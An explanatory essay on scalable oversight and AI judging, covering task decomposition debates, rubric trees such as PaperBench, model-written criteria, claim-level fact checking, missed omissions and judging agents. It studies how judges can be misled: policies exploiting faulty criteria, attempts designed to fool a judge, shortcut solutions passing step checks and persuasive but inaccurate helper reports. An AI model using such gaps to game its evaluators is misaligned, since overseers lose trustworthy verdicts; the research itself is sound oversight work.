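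If they did, Yudkowsky argues, they would be following instructions that none of them understood. He compares them to the person in John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who speaks only English answers messages in Chinese by following rules. That person could order a meal in Chinese but could not make the order reflect their own tastes. Similarly, good and honest workers could not tell whether the group was using its technique for good or evil, so their goodness would not make the group good. This means that a helper in an evaluation can object only to what it understands, and perhaps nobody understands the whole.

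Christiano agreed that well-intentioned parts can add up to a harmful whole, and said the proposal does not assume otherwise. In his view, misalignment results from particular kinds of optimisation. Developers would start with weak agents that don't perform such optimisation, then combine them in a way that doesn't introduce it. Whether this can produce a highly capable system depends on how far thinking can be divided. Christiano hoped to settle that by experiment, using simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results.

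In a deliberately one-sided critique, alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that ordinary working life already shows how hard it is to divide mental work, since companies have every incentive to do it well and still struggle. One of Ought's early experiments seemed to confirm this. Participants took turns on a programming puzzle, each working for a few minutes and leaving notes for the next person. According to a participant Wentworth spoke to, people spent most of their time catching up and repeating work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone.

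An engineer who joined the discussion explained why this happens. Ten people can design a better device than one, but only by explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the project. The best fix for a laser problem might be to change the software, which someone who knows only the laser would never suggest. The engineer expected the project to collapse if a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

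Wentworth also worries that if helpers at each level of a large tree pass on whatever they find most convincing, the person at the top receives the most persuasive messages, which may not be the most accurate. For example, a helper near the bottom might ignore its question and send up an urgent-sounding argument about something else. This could happen even if every helper is honest.

There are reasons to expect AI helpers to do better than companies. Wei Dai pointed out that economists usually blame organisations' failings on conflicting interests, which copies of one person or model might not have. Wentworth replied that start-ups of about 20 people with the same goal still have trouble coordinating. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that developers could teach one model an elaborate way of working together and then copy it, while a company has to train every employee. Wentworth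 agreed that this was an advantage, but thought that proponents should test it on people first. Shah had also predicted that the puzzle experiment would go badly because the turns were too short, and was more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

Most of this argument is about solving problems, and judging a solution may be easier to divide. A helper who finds one false step in a proof is useful even without understanding the rest. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of notes for a 2023 course on AI safety, expresses doubt that enough ordinary thinkers can always match a better one. It cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a large team of amateurs coordinated by grandmasters. The notes still conclude that dividing tasks would help people check the work of AI systems that are at about human level.

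However, the film reviews and book summaries involved judging, and context still went missing. Helpers can find a false step when it is in the piece they receive. They are much less likely to notice missing evidence or a theme that runs through a book, because no single piece shows it. The most direct remedy is to let each helper read as much of the artefact as it needs but ask it to judge only one aspect. That would probably have prevented the mistakes about the activists and the dance, but it would not help with Yudkowsky's example, where the workers could read everything and still not understand it.

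## How is an evaluation broken into criteria?

When each helper reads the whole artefact but judges only one aspect of it, a rubric sets out the aspects in advance as a list or tree of criteria. Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys how AI researchers adapted the practice. It distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions such as accuracy and clarity, from atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question.

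### Fixed dimensions or criteria for one artefact

The simplest rubrics apply the same dimensions to every artefact. A conference might have its reviewers score each paper for originality, correctness and clarity. The scores are easy to compare, but a reviewer scoring "correctness" must still work out what could be wrong with each paper. Someone who writes a criterion for one artefact does some of that work beforehand. For the clinic paper, they might write "the analysis counts blank outcomes as missed appointments".

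Some rubrics combine general criteria with criteria specific to each item. *ReviewGrounder* (2026), which concerns peer reviews written by AI, starts with eight dimensions of a good review, such as whether its criticisms rest on evidence. It uses a reference review to turn these dimensions into specific criteria for each paper.

Criteria also come from different sources, which Chen and colleagues list as task instructions, model behaviour, and outside knowledge such as laws or professional standards. *SESSE* (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026) takes criteria from a judge's own mistakes. It collects cases where the judge preferred the wrong answer and has the judge turn them into questions for future cases. The judge votes on each question separately, so a person can see which questions decided the verdict.

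### From the leaves to the root

In an atomic rubric, let g_k be 1 if the artefact meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and let w_k be the weight of that criterion. The score is

S = Σ w_k g_k,

which is the total weight of the criteria that the artefact meets. If all the weights add up to 1, S runs from 0 to 1.

A tree starts with one broad requirement, the root, and divides it into narrower ones until each is easy to judge. Helpers judge only the leaves, the criteria at the ends of the branches. Each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. This is a small invented tree for the clinic paper, with weights in brackets:

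| Branch | Leaf | Met? | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (2) | The data match their documentation (1) | Yes | 25% |
| | The analysis counts blank outcomes as missed appointments (3) | No | |
| Analysis (2) | The code reproduces the numbers in the paper (1) | Yes | 100% |
| | The statistical tests suit the study (1) | Yes | |
| Reporting (1) | The paper cites the main earlier studies (1) | Yes | 50% |
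| | The abstract claims no more than the results support (1) | No | |

The score at the root is (2 × 25% + 2 × 100% + 1 × 50%) / 5 = 60%. The formula gives the same result when each leaf's w_k is the product of the weights along its path. The leaf about blank outcomes has three quarters of the weight in a branch that has two fifths of the total, so its w_k is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, and failing it lowers the score by 30 percentage points.

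Working code and good citations partly make up for the wrong main result, as they do in a simple count of passes. If the rubric's writer had not thought to add a leaf for blank outcomes, the data branch would score 100% and the paper would score even higher, at 90%.

One advantage of a tree is that dividing a criterion doesn't make it count for more. If someone replaced the leaf about reproducing the numbers with 20 leaves, one for each number, the analysis branch would still determine 40% of the score. In a list with equal weights, those 20 criteria would outweigh everything else.

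### Criteria written by experts

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses much larger trees. AI agents had to reproduce the experiments in 20 machine learning papers without using the authors' code. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 leaves in total, with 69 in the smallest and 1,963 in the largest.

Two research engineers drafted each rubric and colleagues reviewed it. One of the paper's original authors then checked it, often over several rounds. The whole process took weeks per paper. The team contacted 42 authors to find 20 willing to take part. The engineers kept dividing criteria until they thought an expert who knew the paper could check each leaf in less than 15 minutes. They weighted each criterion by its importance relative to its siblings (the other children of the same parent), not by its difficulty.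 The agents never saw the rubrics, so they could not aim for particular criteria.

Some leaves concern whether the code is correct, others whether it ran, and the rest whether the results match those in the paper. An attempt can earn partial credit from the first two types without matching the paper's results, so the overall score is easy to misread. On three of the papers, the best attempts by people who had or were studying for a machine learning PhD scored 41.4% overall, with 72.4% on the code leaves but 8.9% on the results leaves. Judging whether a finding holds up therefore requires the scores on the results leaves as well as the overall score.

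OpenAI's o3-mini judged each leaf separately. It received the paper, the criteria above and beside the leaf, and the most relevant files from the attempt. To test this judge, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers themselves. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of deserved passes it gave. A perfect judge would score 1, and random marking scored 0.49. The model scored 0.83 overall, 0.94 on results, 0.82 on execution and 0.72 on code. It cost about $66 per attempt, compared with an estimated $1,200 for an expert.

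The judge was least reliable on the code leaves, where agents earned most of their points, though its overall figure looks good. The best agent in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 35.4% on code and less than 2% on each of the other two types. The researchers left for future work testing the judge on attempts designed to fool it, which training on its verdicts could produce.

Very fine criteria may not always be necessary. In a preliminary experiment on one attempt, Starace and colleagues merged everything below the third level of the tree and had the model score each branch as a whole. This cut the cost to a tenth and hardly changed the score, although they also saw cases where merging worked badly. They expect better judges to need less splitting.

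### Criteria written by models

Developers who train a model on thousands of prompts cannot spend weeks on a rubric for each one. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes Recursive Rubric Decomposition, a method developed at Meta in which a model writes the criteria. It is based on the idea that a criterion many answers meet is too broad to separate better answers from worse ones.

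1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model proposes two narrower ones.
3. A filter removes criteria that favour the answers of a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, over those of a stronger one, GPT-4o.
4. A second filter removes criteria that largely repeat existing ones, or contradict them.
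5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
6. A formula sets the weights, giving less weight to correlated criteria, which the same answers tend to pass or fail together.

On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with pairs of answers, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. One question is whether a court hearing a claim of malicious prosecution would admit evidence of a student's reputation for dishonesty. At first, a criterion required only that the answer consider the legal elements of malicious prosecution. The final version names the four elements the answer has to identify, such as malice and the absence of probable cause. A judge with little legal knowledge can check the final version much more easily.

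Splitting can also make the criteria worse. Another prompt asks for a sales email that is as short as possible. The initial seven criteria include a 100-word limit and discourage technical jargon. The final 30 replace the limit with a vague criterion about concise language. They also reward statistics, case studies, a metaphor and details of the technology, so an email that met all 30 could hardly be short. Two of them reward almost the same remark about search rankings.

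The method estimates the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the criteria's results vary together, and sets the weights proportional to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where **1** is a column of ones. This requires no human judgments about which answers are better. Suppose that three criteria vary equally, the first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent of both. Their weights are about 30%, 30% and 40%, so the correlated pair determines 60% of the score, instead of 67% with equal weights. Even if the two were almost identical, they would still determine about 59%. The formula therefore corrects only part of the double counting, and the method still needs the filter for duplicates.

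Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics by having a judge choose the better of two answers. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench and about 10,200 pairs from PPE, a collection of human preferences. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
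| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Full method | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Criteria written from the prompt alone made both judges worse than having no rubric, and on JudgeBench worse than guessing. Shen and colleagues think the generic criteria distracted the judges. For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, most of the improvement over these criteria came from showing the model some answers before it wrote the criteria. In the other three columns, this step alone did not beat having no rubric, but the full method did.

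The results depend heavily on the sample answers. When GPT-4o wrote all of them, its accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 62.3%. The special weights matter much less. Accuracy was 72.4% when a model chose the weights instead, a difference of about three pairs. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same formula to a different set of criteria. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point with one judge and rose by 0.3 points with another.

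Shen and colleagues also used their rubrics to train two small models. The reward rose by up to 160% for Qwen3-4B and 60% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubric methods. These increases are hard to compare because each method calculates the reward from its own criteria, so separate tests are more informative. On BiGGen Bench, which covers general abilities, Qwen3-4B improved from 77.9% to 82.8%, compared with 79.2% when it was trained with the simpler rubrics written after seeing sample answers. On HealthBench-Hard, where physicians wrote the criteria, it improved from 55.9% to 61.7%, compared with 59.3% with the simpler rubrics. The method seems to help, but the improvements on these tests are far smaller than the rise in reward.

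### Is the stronger model's answer better?

The filter in step 3 relies on the assumption that a good criterion favours the stronger model. Shen and colleagues accept that this can fail when people prefer caution, brevity, an admission of uncertainty or a refusal. In those cases, they recommend switching the filter off or comparing the answers of several strong models.

If GPT-4o guesses confidently at a question while the weaker model responds that it needs more information, the filter could delete the criterion "admits what it does not know". This is a serious weakness for scalable oversight, because the filter will tend to remove criteria that would catch faults more common in strong models than in weak ones.

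### Who should write the criteria?

People still write much more useful criteria than models do, at least for difficult comparisons. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of answers that are easy to misjudge, for example because the worse answer is longer or better formatted. For each pair, people wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria from the instructions alone, without seeing the answers. The researchers then measured how often AI judges chose the better answer:

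| Judge | No rubric | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across seven judges, switching from the model's own criteria to human ones raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points. Having the models generate more rubrics or revise them did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate with two human criteria chosen at random from each list (75.4%) than with its own full rubrics (58.0%).

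Models tend to omit requirements that nobody stated. They may not consider whether a task is possible, whether the user has left out something essential, or whether the right response is to refuse. One user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human criteria required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's criteria covered only the calculation, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. The gap was widest on safety questions, where one method using Gemini 3 Flash was right 25.3% of the time with the model's criteria and 91.3% with human ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where models may capture the general intent of a rubric but miss the detailed clinical criteria that people include.

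Experts leave out criteria too. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of AI agents on open research problems, scientists wrote rubrics before seeing the agents' papers. The rubrics covered nearly all the weaknesses the scientists later found in the papers. The criticisms that the rubrics missed or misjudged were mostly subjective, such as one expert's complaint that a paper didn't tell a story. The study therefore recommends using rubrics to check necessary conditions and experts to judge scientific merit.

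Human lists can also miss criteria that would be easy to check. Zhang and colleagues count a model's criterion as a hallucination if it matches nothing on the human list, which was true of 54% to 76% of criteria, depending on the method. Some of those may have been good criteria that people had missed. When Qian and colleagues compared model-written trees with expert rubrics, one AI judge classed 11% of the models' criteria as valid additions and another classed 27%. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but it is probably not zero.

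This suggests dividing the work between people and models. For *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.4 drafted a rubric for each paper, and the researchers reviewed the drafts and corrected them as needed. Starace and colleagues found this harder with their much larger trees, because models struggled to write a reliable rubric from start to finish and people struggled to review the result. It might work better for experts to write the few criteria that should decide the verdict and let models add the details.

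### Testing the criteria

Faulty criteria give the policy something to exploit, no matter who writes them. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates how a missing essential criterion can leave a factual error unchecked, and how a criterion that is too vague can let a wrong answer pass.

In a tree, the children of a criterion may also fail to cover everything their parent requires. Starace and colleagues built their trees on the assumption that an artefact which meets all the children also meets the parent. In October 2026, Qian and colleagues proposed checking this whenever a criterion is split. A model first suggests several possible sets of children. The method rejects any set that does not cover the parent, or whose criteria overlap, are unclear or are irrelevant to the task. Two AI judges then apply the remaining sets to six sample answers, two strong, two medium and two weak. The method picks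 the set that best separates the answers, favouring sets on which the judges agree and whose criteria do not all rank the answers the same way. Once the tree is complete, a final check looks for gaps and overlaps across all the leaves.

Both kinds of check are necessary. In a separate experiment, Qian and colleagues selected revised criteria only by how they worked on sample answers, and 17.8% of the selected revisions were invalid for the task. Checking the meaning first reduced this to zero. On JudgeBench, the full method scored 64.3%, compared with 61.7% without the checks on meaning and 62.9% without the sample answers. The same judge scored 63.1% with no rubric, so the benefit on that test was small, but the method beat using no rubric on all six tests, by ten points on one of them.

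This approach doesn't require assuming that the stronger model's answer is better, because it measures only how far apart a criterion places the answers. But that measure therefore can't rule out a criterion that ranks the worse answers first.

Qian and colleagues also found that a tree helps a judge more as context for each leaf than as a way to decide which leaves to skip. They planted faults in several branches of an answer and tested whether a judge could identify exactly which leaves the answer failed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 23.9% of the time when it judged each leaf without seeing the tree. When it first picked out suspicious branches and examined only those, it succeeded 16.4% of the time, because if it skipped a faulty branch, it missed every fault inside. It did best, at 28.2%, when it judged every leaf and could also see the broader criteria above it.

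*Rubricon* (2026) looks for missing criteria by having a model write an answer designed to satisfy the whole rubric. A reviewer lists what the answer still lacks, and a model turns the valid points into new criteria, ignoring any that matter only for that answer's approach. If the clinic rubric had no leaf about blank outcomes, a paper based on data with the 1,800 missed appointments deleted could still satisfy the whole rubric. A reviewer who noticed the deletion could add the missing leaf before training began.

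## When does splitting make the verdict worse?

Shen and colleagues found that poorly chosen criteria can make a judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. Even when every check is relevant and every helper gets its check right, splitting can still make the verdict worse if the work being judged omits something that no check covers, or if the fault lies in how correct parts fit together.

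### Checking a text claim by claim

Both problems affect a common way of checking factual writing. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a long text into "atomic facts", checks each one against a knowledge source and reports the share that the source supports. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) works similarly but searches for the evidence. *MedScore* (2025) credits FActScore with popularising this procedure.

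The score depends on how finely the method splits the text. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example of a sentence about an athlete who won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. The sentence could count as one fact or as three, covering the medal, the competition and the date. Two published methods found averages of 20.2 and 32.9 claims per biography. Suppose one method finds 18 true claims and two false ones, for a score of 90%. If another method splits each false claim into three false ones, the same text scores 75%. *DnDScore* (2024) points out that restoring the context that isolated claims lose can also distort the score, because the judge may then verify the same background many times.

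Even with a perfect method of splitting, the score covers only what the text contains, so a biography consisting of one true sentence scores 100%.

### Splitting the answer or the reference

Xinran Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured how much this matters. A judge receives a question, a reference answer and the answer to be assessed. It must label the answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported by the reference. An answer that is correct but leaves out part of the reference counts as partially supported. Zhang compared four designs:

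- **Split the answer.** The judge lists the claims in the answer and checks each against the reference.
- **Judge holistically.** The judge considers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, with instructions not to split the answer into claims.
- **Split the reference.** The judge lists the claims in the reference and checks whether the answer covers each one.
- **Split both.** The judge makes and checks both lists.

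Each design uses a single call to one model, so the experiment tests decomposition without delegation to helpers.

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and paired each question with two answers. One was an exact copy of the reference, which Zhang labelled as supported. On TruthfulQA, the other was a false answer, typically a common misconception, which Zhang labelled as unsupported. ASQA has ambiguous questions with several correct answers, and QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list. For these two datasets, Zhang made the other answer by keeping only the first half of the correct answers, and labelled it as partially supported. The table shows how often each judge chose the right label.

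| Dataset and judge | Split the answer | Holistic | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| TruthfulQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| ASQA, Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| ASQA, GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| ASQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |
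| QAMPARI, Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| QAMPARI, GPT-4.1 | 92.8% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| QAMPARI, Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.3% |

On ASQA, splitting the answer was clearly worse than not splitting. Two of the three judges did little better than the 50% a judge would score by labelling everything as supported. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer, compared with 47% when it judged holistically and 87% when it split the reference. Splitting the reference used 28–29% more tokens than holistic judgment. Splitting both used even more tokens and was less accurate on ASQA than splitting the reference alone.

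One ASQA question is when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. According to the reference, work on the bridge started on 28 July 1923 and work on the arch on 26 October 1928. The answer gives only the 1923 date. When Opus 4.6 split the answer, the only date to check was correct, so it labelled the answer as supported. When it split the reference, its list included the arch date, so it could detect that the answer omitted it.

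A list of an answer's claims doesn't include what the answer leaves out, and telling the judge to look for omissions doesn't add them. When Zhang tried a version of the prompt that asked for "factual accuracy and completeness", Opus 4.6 still scored 78% on a sample of 50 ASQA answers, compared with 88–94% for three holistic prompts.

The order reversed on TruthfulQA, where splitting the answer did slightly better than judging it holistically. For Opus 4.6, the difference was only two answers out of 400 and could easily be chance, but it was statistically significant for Gemini Flash Lite and for Sonnet 4.6, a fourth judge Zhang tested on these two designs. False answers in this dataset contradict the reference, and Zhang suggests that going through the claims one by one helps a judge notice contradictions. For example, one answer states that you have to drive on the right side of the road,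 while the reference states that it depends on the country. Opus 4.6 correctly labelled this answer unsupported when it split the answer, but partially supported when it judged holistically.

### Does every omission count as a fault?

The ASQA results depend on a strict standard of completeness. Zhang made the incomplete answers by removing part of the reference, and a judge that splits the reference performs almost exactly the check needed to detect the missing part. The judge's high score shows that it can enforce this standard, but doesn't show that people would want it enforced.

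Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers personally, and disagreed with nine of the constructed labels. All nine were ASQA answers that Zhang considered correct, though not exhaustive. One gave the date when the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US constitution, which was what the question asked, but the reference also covered its passage earlier that year. With Zhang's labels, the order of the designs reversed for all three judges. These are the results for Opus 4.6:

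| Correct verdicts out of 60 | Split the answer | Holistic | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed labels | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| Zhang's labels | 54 | 52 | 50 |

This sample shows that the ranking of the designs can depend on what counts as a fault. It cannot establish which design is better in general, because it is small and had one annotator, who may have known what the judges had decided.

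In another test, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote their own answers to 50 ASQA questions. Judges that split the reference accepted 19 to 36 of the 100 answers as fully supported, while holistic judges accepted 30 to 74. Some of these answers were incomplete, so it isn't clear which judges were too strict or too lenient. If the reference contains details that nobody needs, splitting it will penalise good answers. Evaluation designers should therefore decide whether the verdict is about correctness or coverage before choosing what to split.

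### Finding omissions without a reference answer

The artefacts that most need splitting rarely come with a reference answer, but a judge can sometimes use an artefact's source to list what it should contain. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on clinical notes, which AI systems now draft from recordings of consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 298 pairs, one note omitted a fact established in the consultation transcript, and in the other 202, one note contained an added or altered detail.

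The researchers tested eight judge designs and measured how well each distinguished the faulty note from its correct version, where guessing would score 50%. The designs scored 79–94% on added or altered content but only 50–63% on omissions. Rewording the prompt, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not make the judges usable for finding omissions. Doctors may not share this weakness, since physicians in an earlier study cited by Fox and colleagues caught omissions about as often as other errors.

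It helped to list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note contained each one. A system that did this in separate steps detected 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes. A single prompt with the same instructions detected 36.9% but wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods missed most notes with omissions, and both failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared under another heading.

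*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models are poor at noticing removed text but do much better when a placeholder marks each gap. A list of expected facts has a similar effect, since it gives the judge something specific to look for. When the judge is checking a note against a transcript, the list can be drawn from the transcript. Making the list is harder in scalable oversight, because no document contains everything that a good research paper should address.

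### When every part is correct

A text can also mislead without containing a false claim. "The company dismissed the engineer. The engineer reported a safety fault" suggests a different story if the two sentences are swapped, but a judge that checks each sentence separately would pass both versions. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a benchmark of such texts, made by distorting summaries of books and television episodes while keeping each claim correct. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, acknowledges that even logically sound claims can mislead, because readers infer more than the claims state. It reports better results for arithmetic, where one system that checks financial claims against company filings accepted none of 600 incorrect claims.

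The same problem arises when a judge assesses reasoning step by step. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied solutions to science problems that reach the correct answer by a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or trying numbers until one fits. In one case, a model had to identify a thallium salt. It recalled thallium sulphate, calculated that the compound is 81% thallium by mass, as the problem required, and gave it as the answer. The calculation was correct, but the model never did the same for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it had not ruled them out. The strategy is at fault, even though no individual step contains an error.

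Such shortcuts are common on hard problems. The researchers had a panel of AI judges, each reading the whole solution, examine 3,528 solutions from 11 models. Among solutions with correct answers, the panel classed between 8% (for Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44% (for GPT-4.1) as shortcuts. The true shares are probably higher, because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts in a test against expert labels.

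Ren and colleagues then tried a step checker, which looks for errors in individual steps, on 109 shortcut solutions and 117 sound ones, all with correct answers. It flagged 85% of the shortcuts but also 53% of the sound solutions, often for small slips. They report a precision of only about 42%, the share of flagged solutions that were shortcuts. In this sample, however, flagging 85% of the shortcuts and 53% of the sound solutions gives about 93 correct flags and 62 false ones, or 60% precision. The lower figure would be right if shortcuts made up about 31% of all solutions. Either way, the step checker is a poor detector, mainly because it raised so many false alarms. It missed only 15% of the shortcuts, fewer than one would expect if most of them consisted entirely of correct steps.

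Whether a shortcut is a fault also depends on what the verdict is for. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive prime numbers with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, tested the numbers nearby and multiplied primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorisation, so the method proves the answer. Someone measuring mathematical ability should reject the solution, but it is acceptable if the user just needs the primes.

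Lee and colleagues found a similar limit with SESSE, their method of turning a judge's past mistakes into questions. It performed worse on reasoning and code, mainly because separate questions cannot establish whether a program runs or a derivation holds from start to finish. For capable judges, its overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of holistic judgment, although the full version needed about 282 model calls per example instead of one. It is sensible to keep at least one helper that reads the whole artefact and looks for this kind of fault, for example by asking whether a different answer would have passed the same checks.

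### Halo effects and the case for separate judgments

People still have good reasons to judge criteria separately. One is to reduce the halo effect, in which a judge's general impression influences its scores on unrelated criteria. For example, a marker who enjoys an essay's style may also give it too much credit for its argument. Psychologists have documented this effect in human ratings since at least 1920, and *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) recommends a separate model call for each criterion to reduce it. Separate scores also give the policy more specific feedback and show which criteria a judge handles badly, which a single overall score can hide. In the paper's test on chatbot conversations, a judge matched the reference labels for factual accuracy 87% of the time, but recognised only 14% of the responses labelled as too long.

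There is some evidence that separate calls reduce the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had AI judges score Brazilian exam essays on five skills, and measured how strongly a judge's five scores were still correlated after accounting for the quality of the essay. When six cheaper models scored each skill in a separate call, the correlation fell for five of them, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This test was exploratory, and the study found no credible evidence that AI judges show more halo than trained human markers.

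A smaller halo effect doesn't necessarily make the scores more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three AI judges on nine sets of human-labelled material, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call. Of the 27 comparisons, 16 showed about equal accuracy and seven were inconclusive. Separate calls were significantly more accurate in two and significantly less accurate in two, and cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much overall. Both comparisons where they were less accurate used essays by language learners, on which a single call was about six points more accurate. The judges returned a verdict on every criterion in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't compare rubrics with holistic judgment. The results suggest that the main reason to pay for separate calls is to get more independent scores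 for each criterion, since they can't be relied on to improve accuracy.

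## How does a judging agent delegate checks and use the reports?

A rubric lists what a judge should look for, but a judge that can only read must find the answers in the text it receives. In the clinic example, the paper did not mention the 1,800 deleted rows, and the helpers found them by running the code and opening the data. A judging agent is a model that can take such steps itself or delegate them, and can choose each step after seeing the result of the last.

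### From reading to investigating

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the verdict of an ordinary AI judge as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the artefact and C is whatever comes with it, such as a rubric or a reference answer. If the decisive evidence is in neither x nor C, the judge has to rely on its existing knowledge.

The November 2026 version of the survey describes a judging agent as a loop. At step t, the agent's state, s_t, holds the artefact and everything the agent has found so far.

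1. The agent chooses an action, a_t. It might open a file, run a program or give a helper a sub-evaluation.
2. It receives an observation, o_t, such as the program's output or the helper's report.
3. It adds the observation to its state, which becomes s_(t+1).
4. It repeats these steps until it stops, at step T, and derives the verdict from the final state: ŷ = g(s_T). The function g is the aggregation rule.

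In the clinic example, the judge's first observations are the five reports. The same number appears in two of them, so the judge chooses to open the documentation and then ask the code helper to repeat the analysis. A judge with a fixed plan would have counted the passes as soon as the reports arrived.

Fixed plans still meet the definition, which requires only that at least one step obtains evidence, verifies something specific, or uses one check's findings to reconsider another judgment. Asking five models with different job titles to score the same paper and then taking a vote does not qualify. A fixed sequence makes a verdict easy to trace, but it risks what You and colleagues call "upstream lock-in". If the first helper draws up a faulty list of claims, every later helper works from it. An agent that can revise its plan has a chance to correct the list, although it can also investigate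 the wrong claim or misread a result.

### Does investigating improve the verdict?

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran the first test of the idea under this name, in *Agent-as-a-Judge*. They wrote 55 small software tasks with 365 requirements in total. One task was to write a program that hides words in images, and its requirements included the resolution of the images and the folder to save them in. Three coding systems, all using GPT-4o, attempted the tasks. Three human experts spent 58 hours judging the results separately, then 28.5 hours discussing their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The table shows how often other verdicts matched that consensus when the AI judges had no record of how the systems had worked.

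| Agreement with the consensus | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI judge | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Judging agent | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| One expert, average of three | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

Every judge looks good in the MetaGPT column because that system met only 22% of the requirements. A judge that marked every requirement as unmet would have agreed with the consensus 78% of the time. For OpenHands, the same approach would have given 57% agreement, and the ordinary judge barely did better. The judging agent did about as well as a single expert, even though the experts had the advantage of having helped form the consensus. The agent had an advantage too, because the researchers used the same tasks to decide which of its components to keep.

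Most of the improvement came from finding the right evidence. On OpenHands, an agent that only answered whether a requirement was met agreed with the consensus 65% of the time. Adding a map of the project's files raised agreement to 76%. Letting the agent read the files then raised it to 82%, and having it locate the files relevant to each requirement raised it to 90%. The researchers also built a planning component and a memory of earlier verdicts, but left both out of the final version because planning was unstable and, with the memory, one wrong verdict could lead to others.

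The agent cost $30.58 and took two hours, compared with an estimated $1,297.50 and 86.5 hours for the experts. That estimate assumes $15 an hour, so real experts would cost far more. The ordinary judge cost $29.63, almost as much as the agent, because it did not select what to read.

These programs had only a few hundred lines of code. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 516 recorded attempts at 155 tasks in web search, file and database management, and office software. For the tasks outside web search, they restored the computer to the state in which the attempt had left it, so the judge could query the database directly instead of relying on a log of what had happened. Access to tools and these environments raised the F1 score by 0.13 on average, but only to 0.72. To save money, the researchers built their agents on GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, so stronger models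 would probably score higher.

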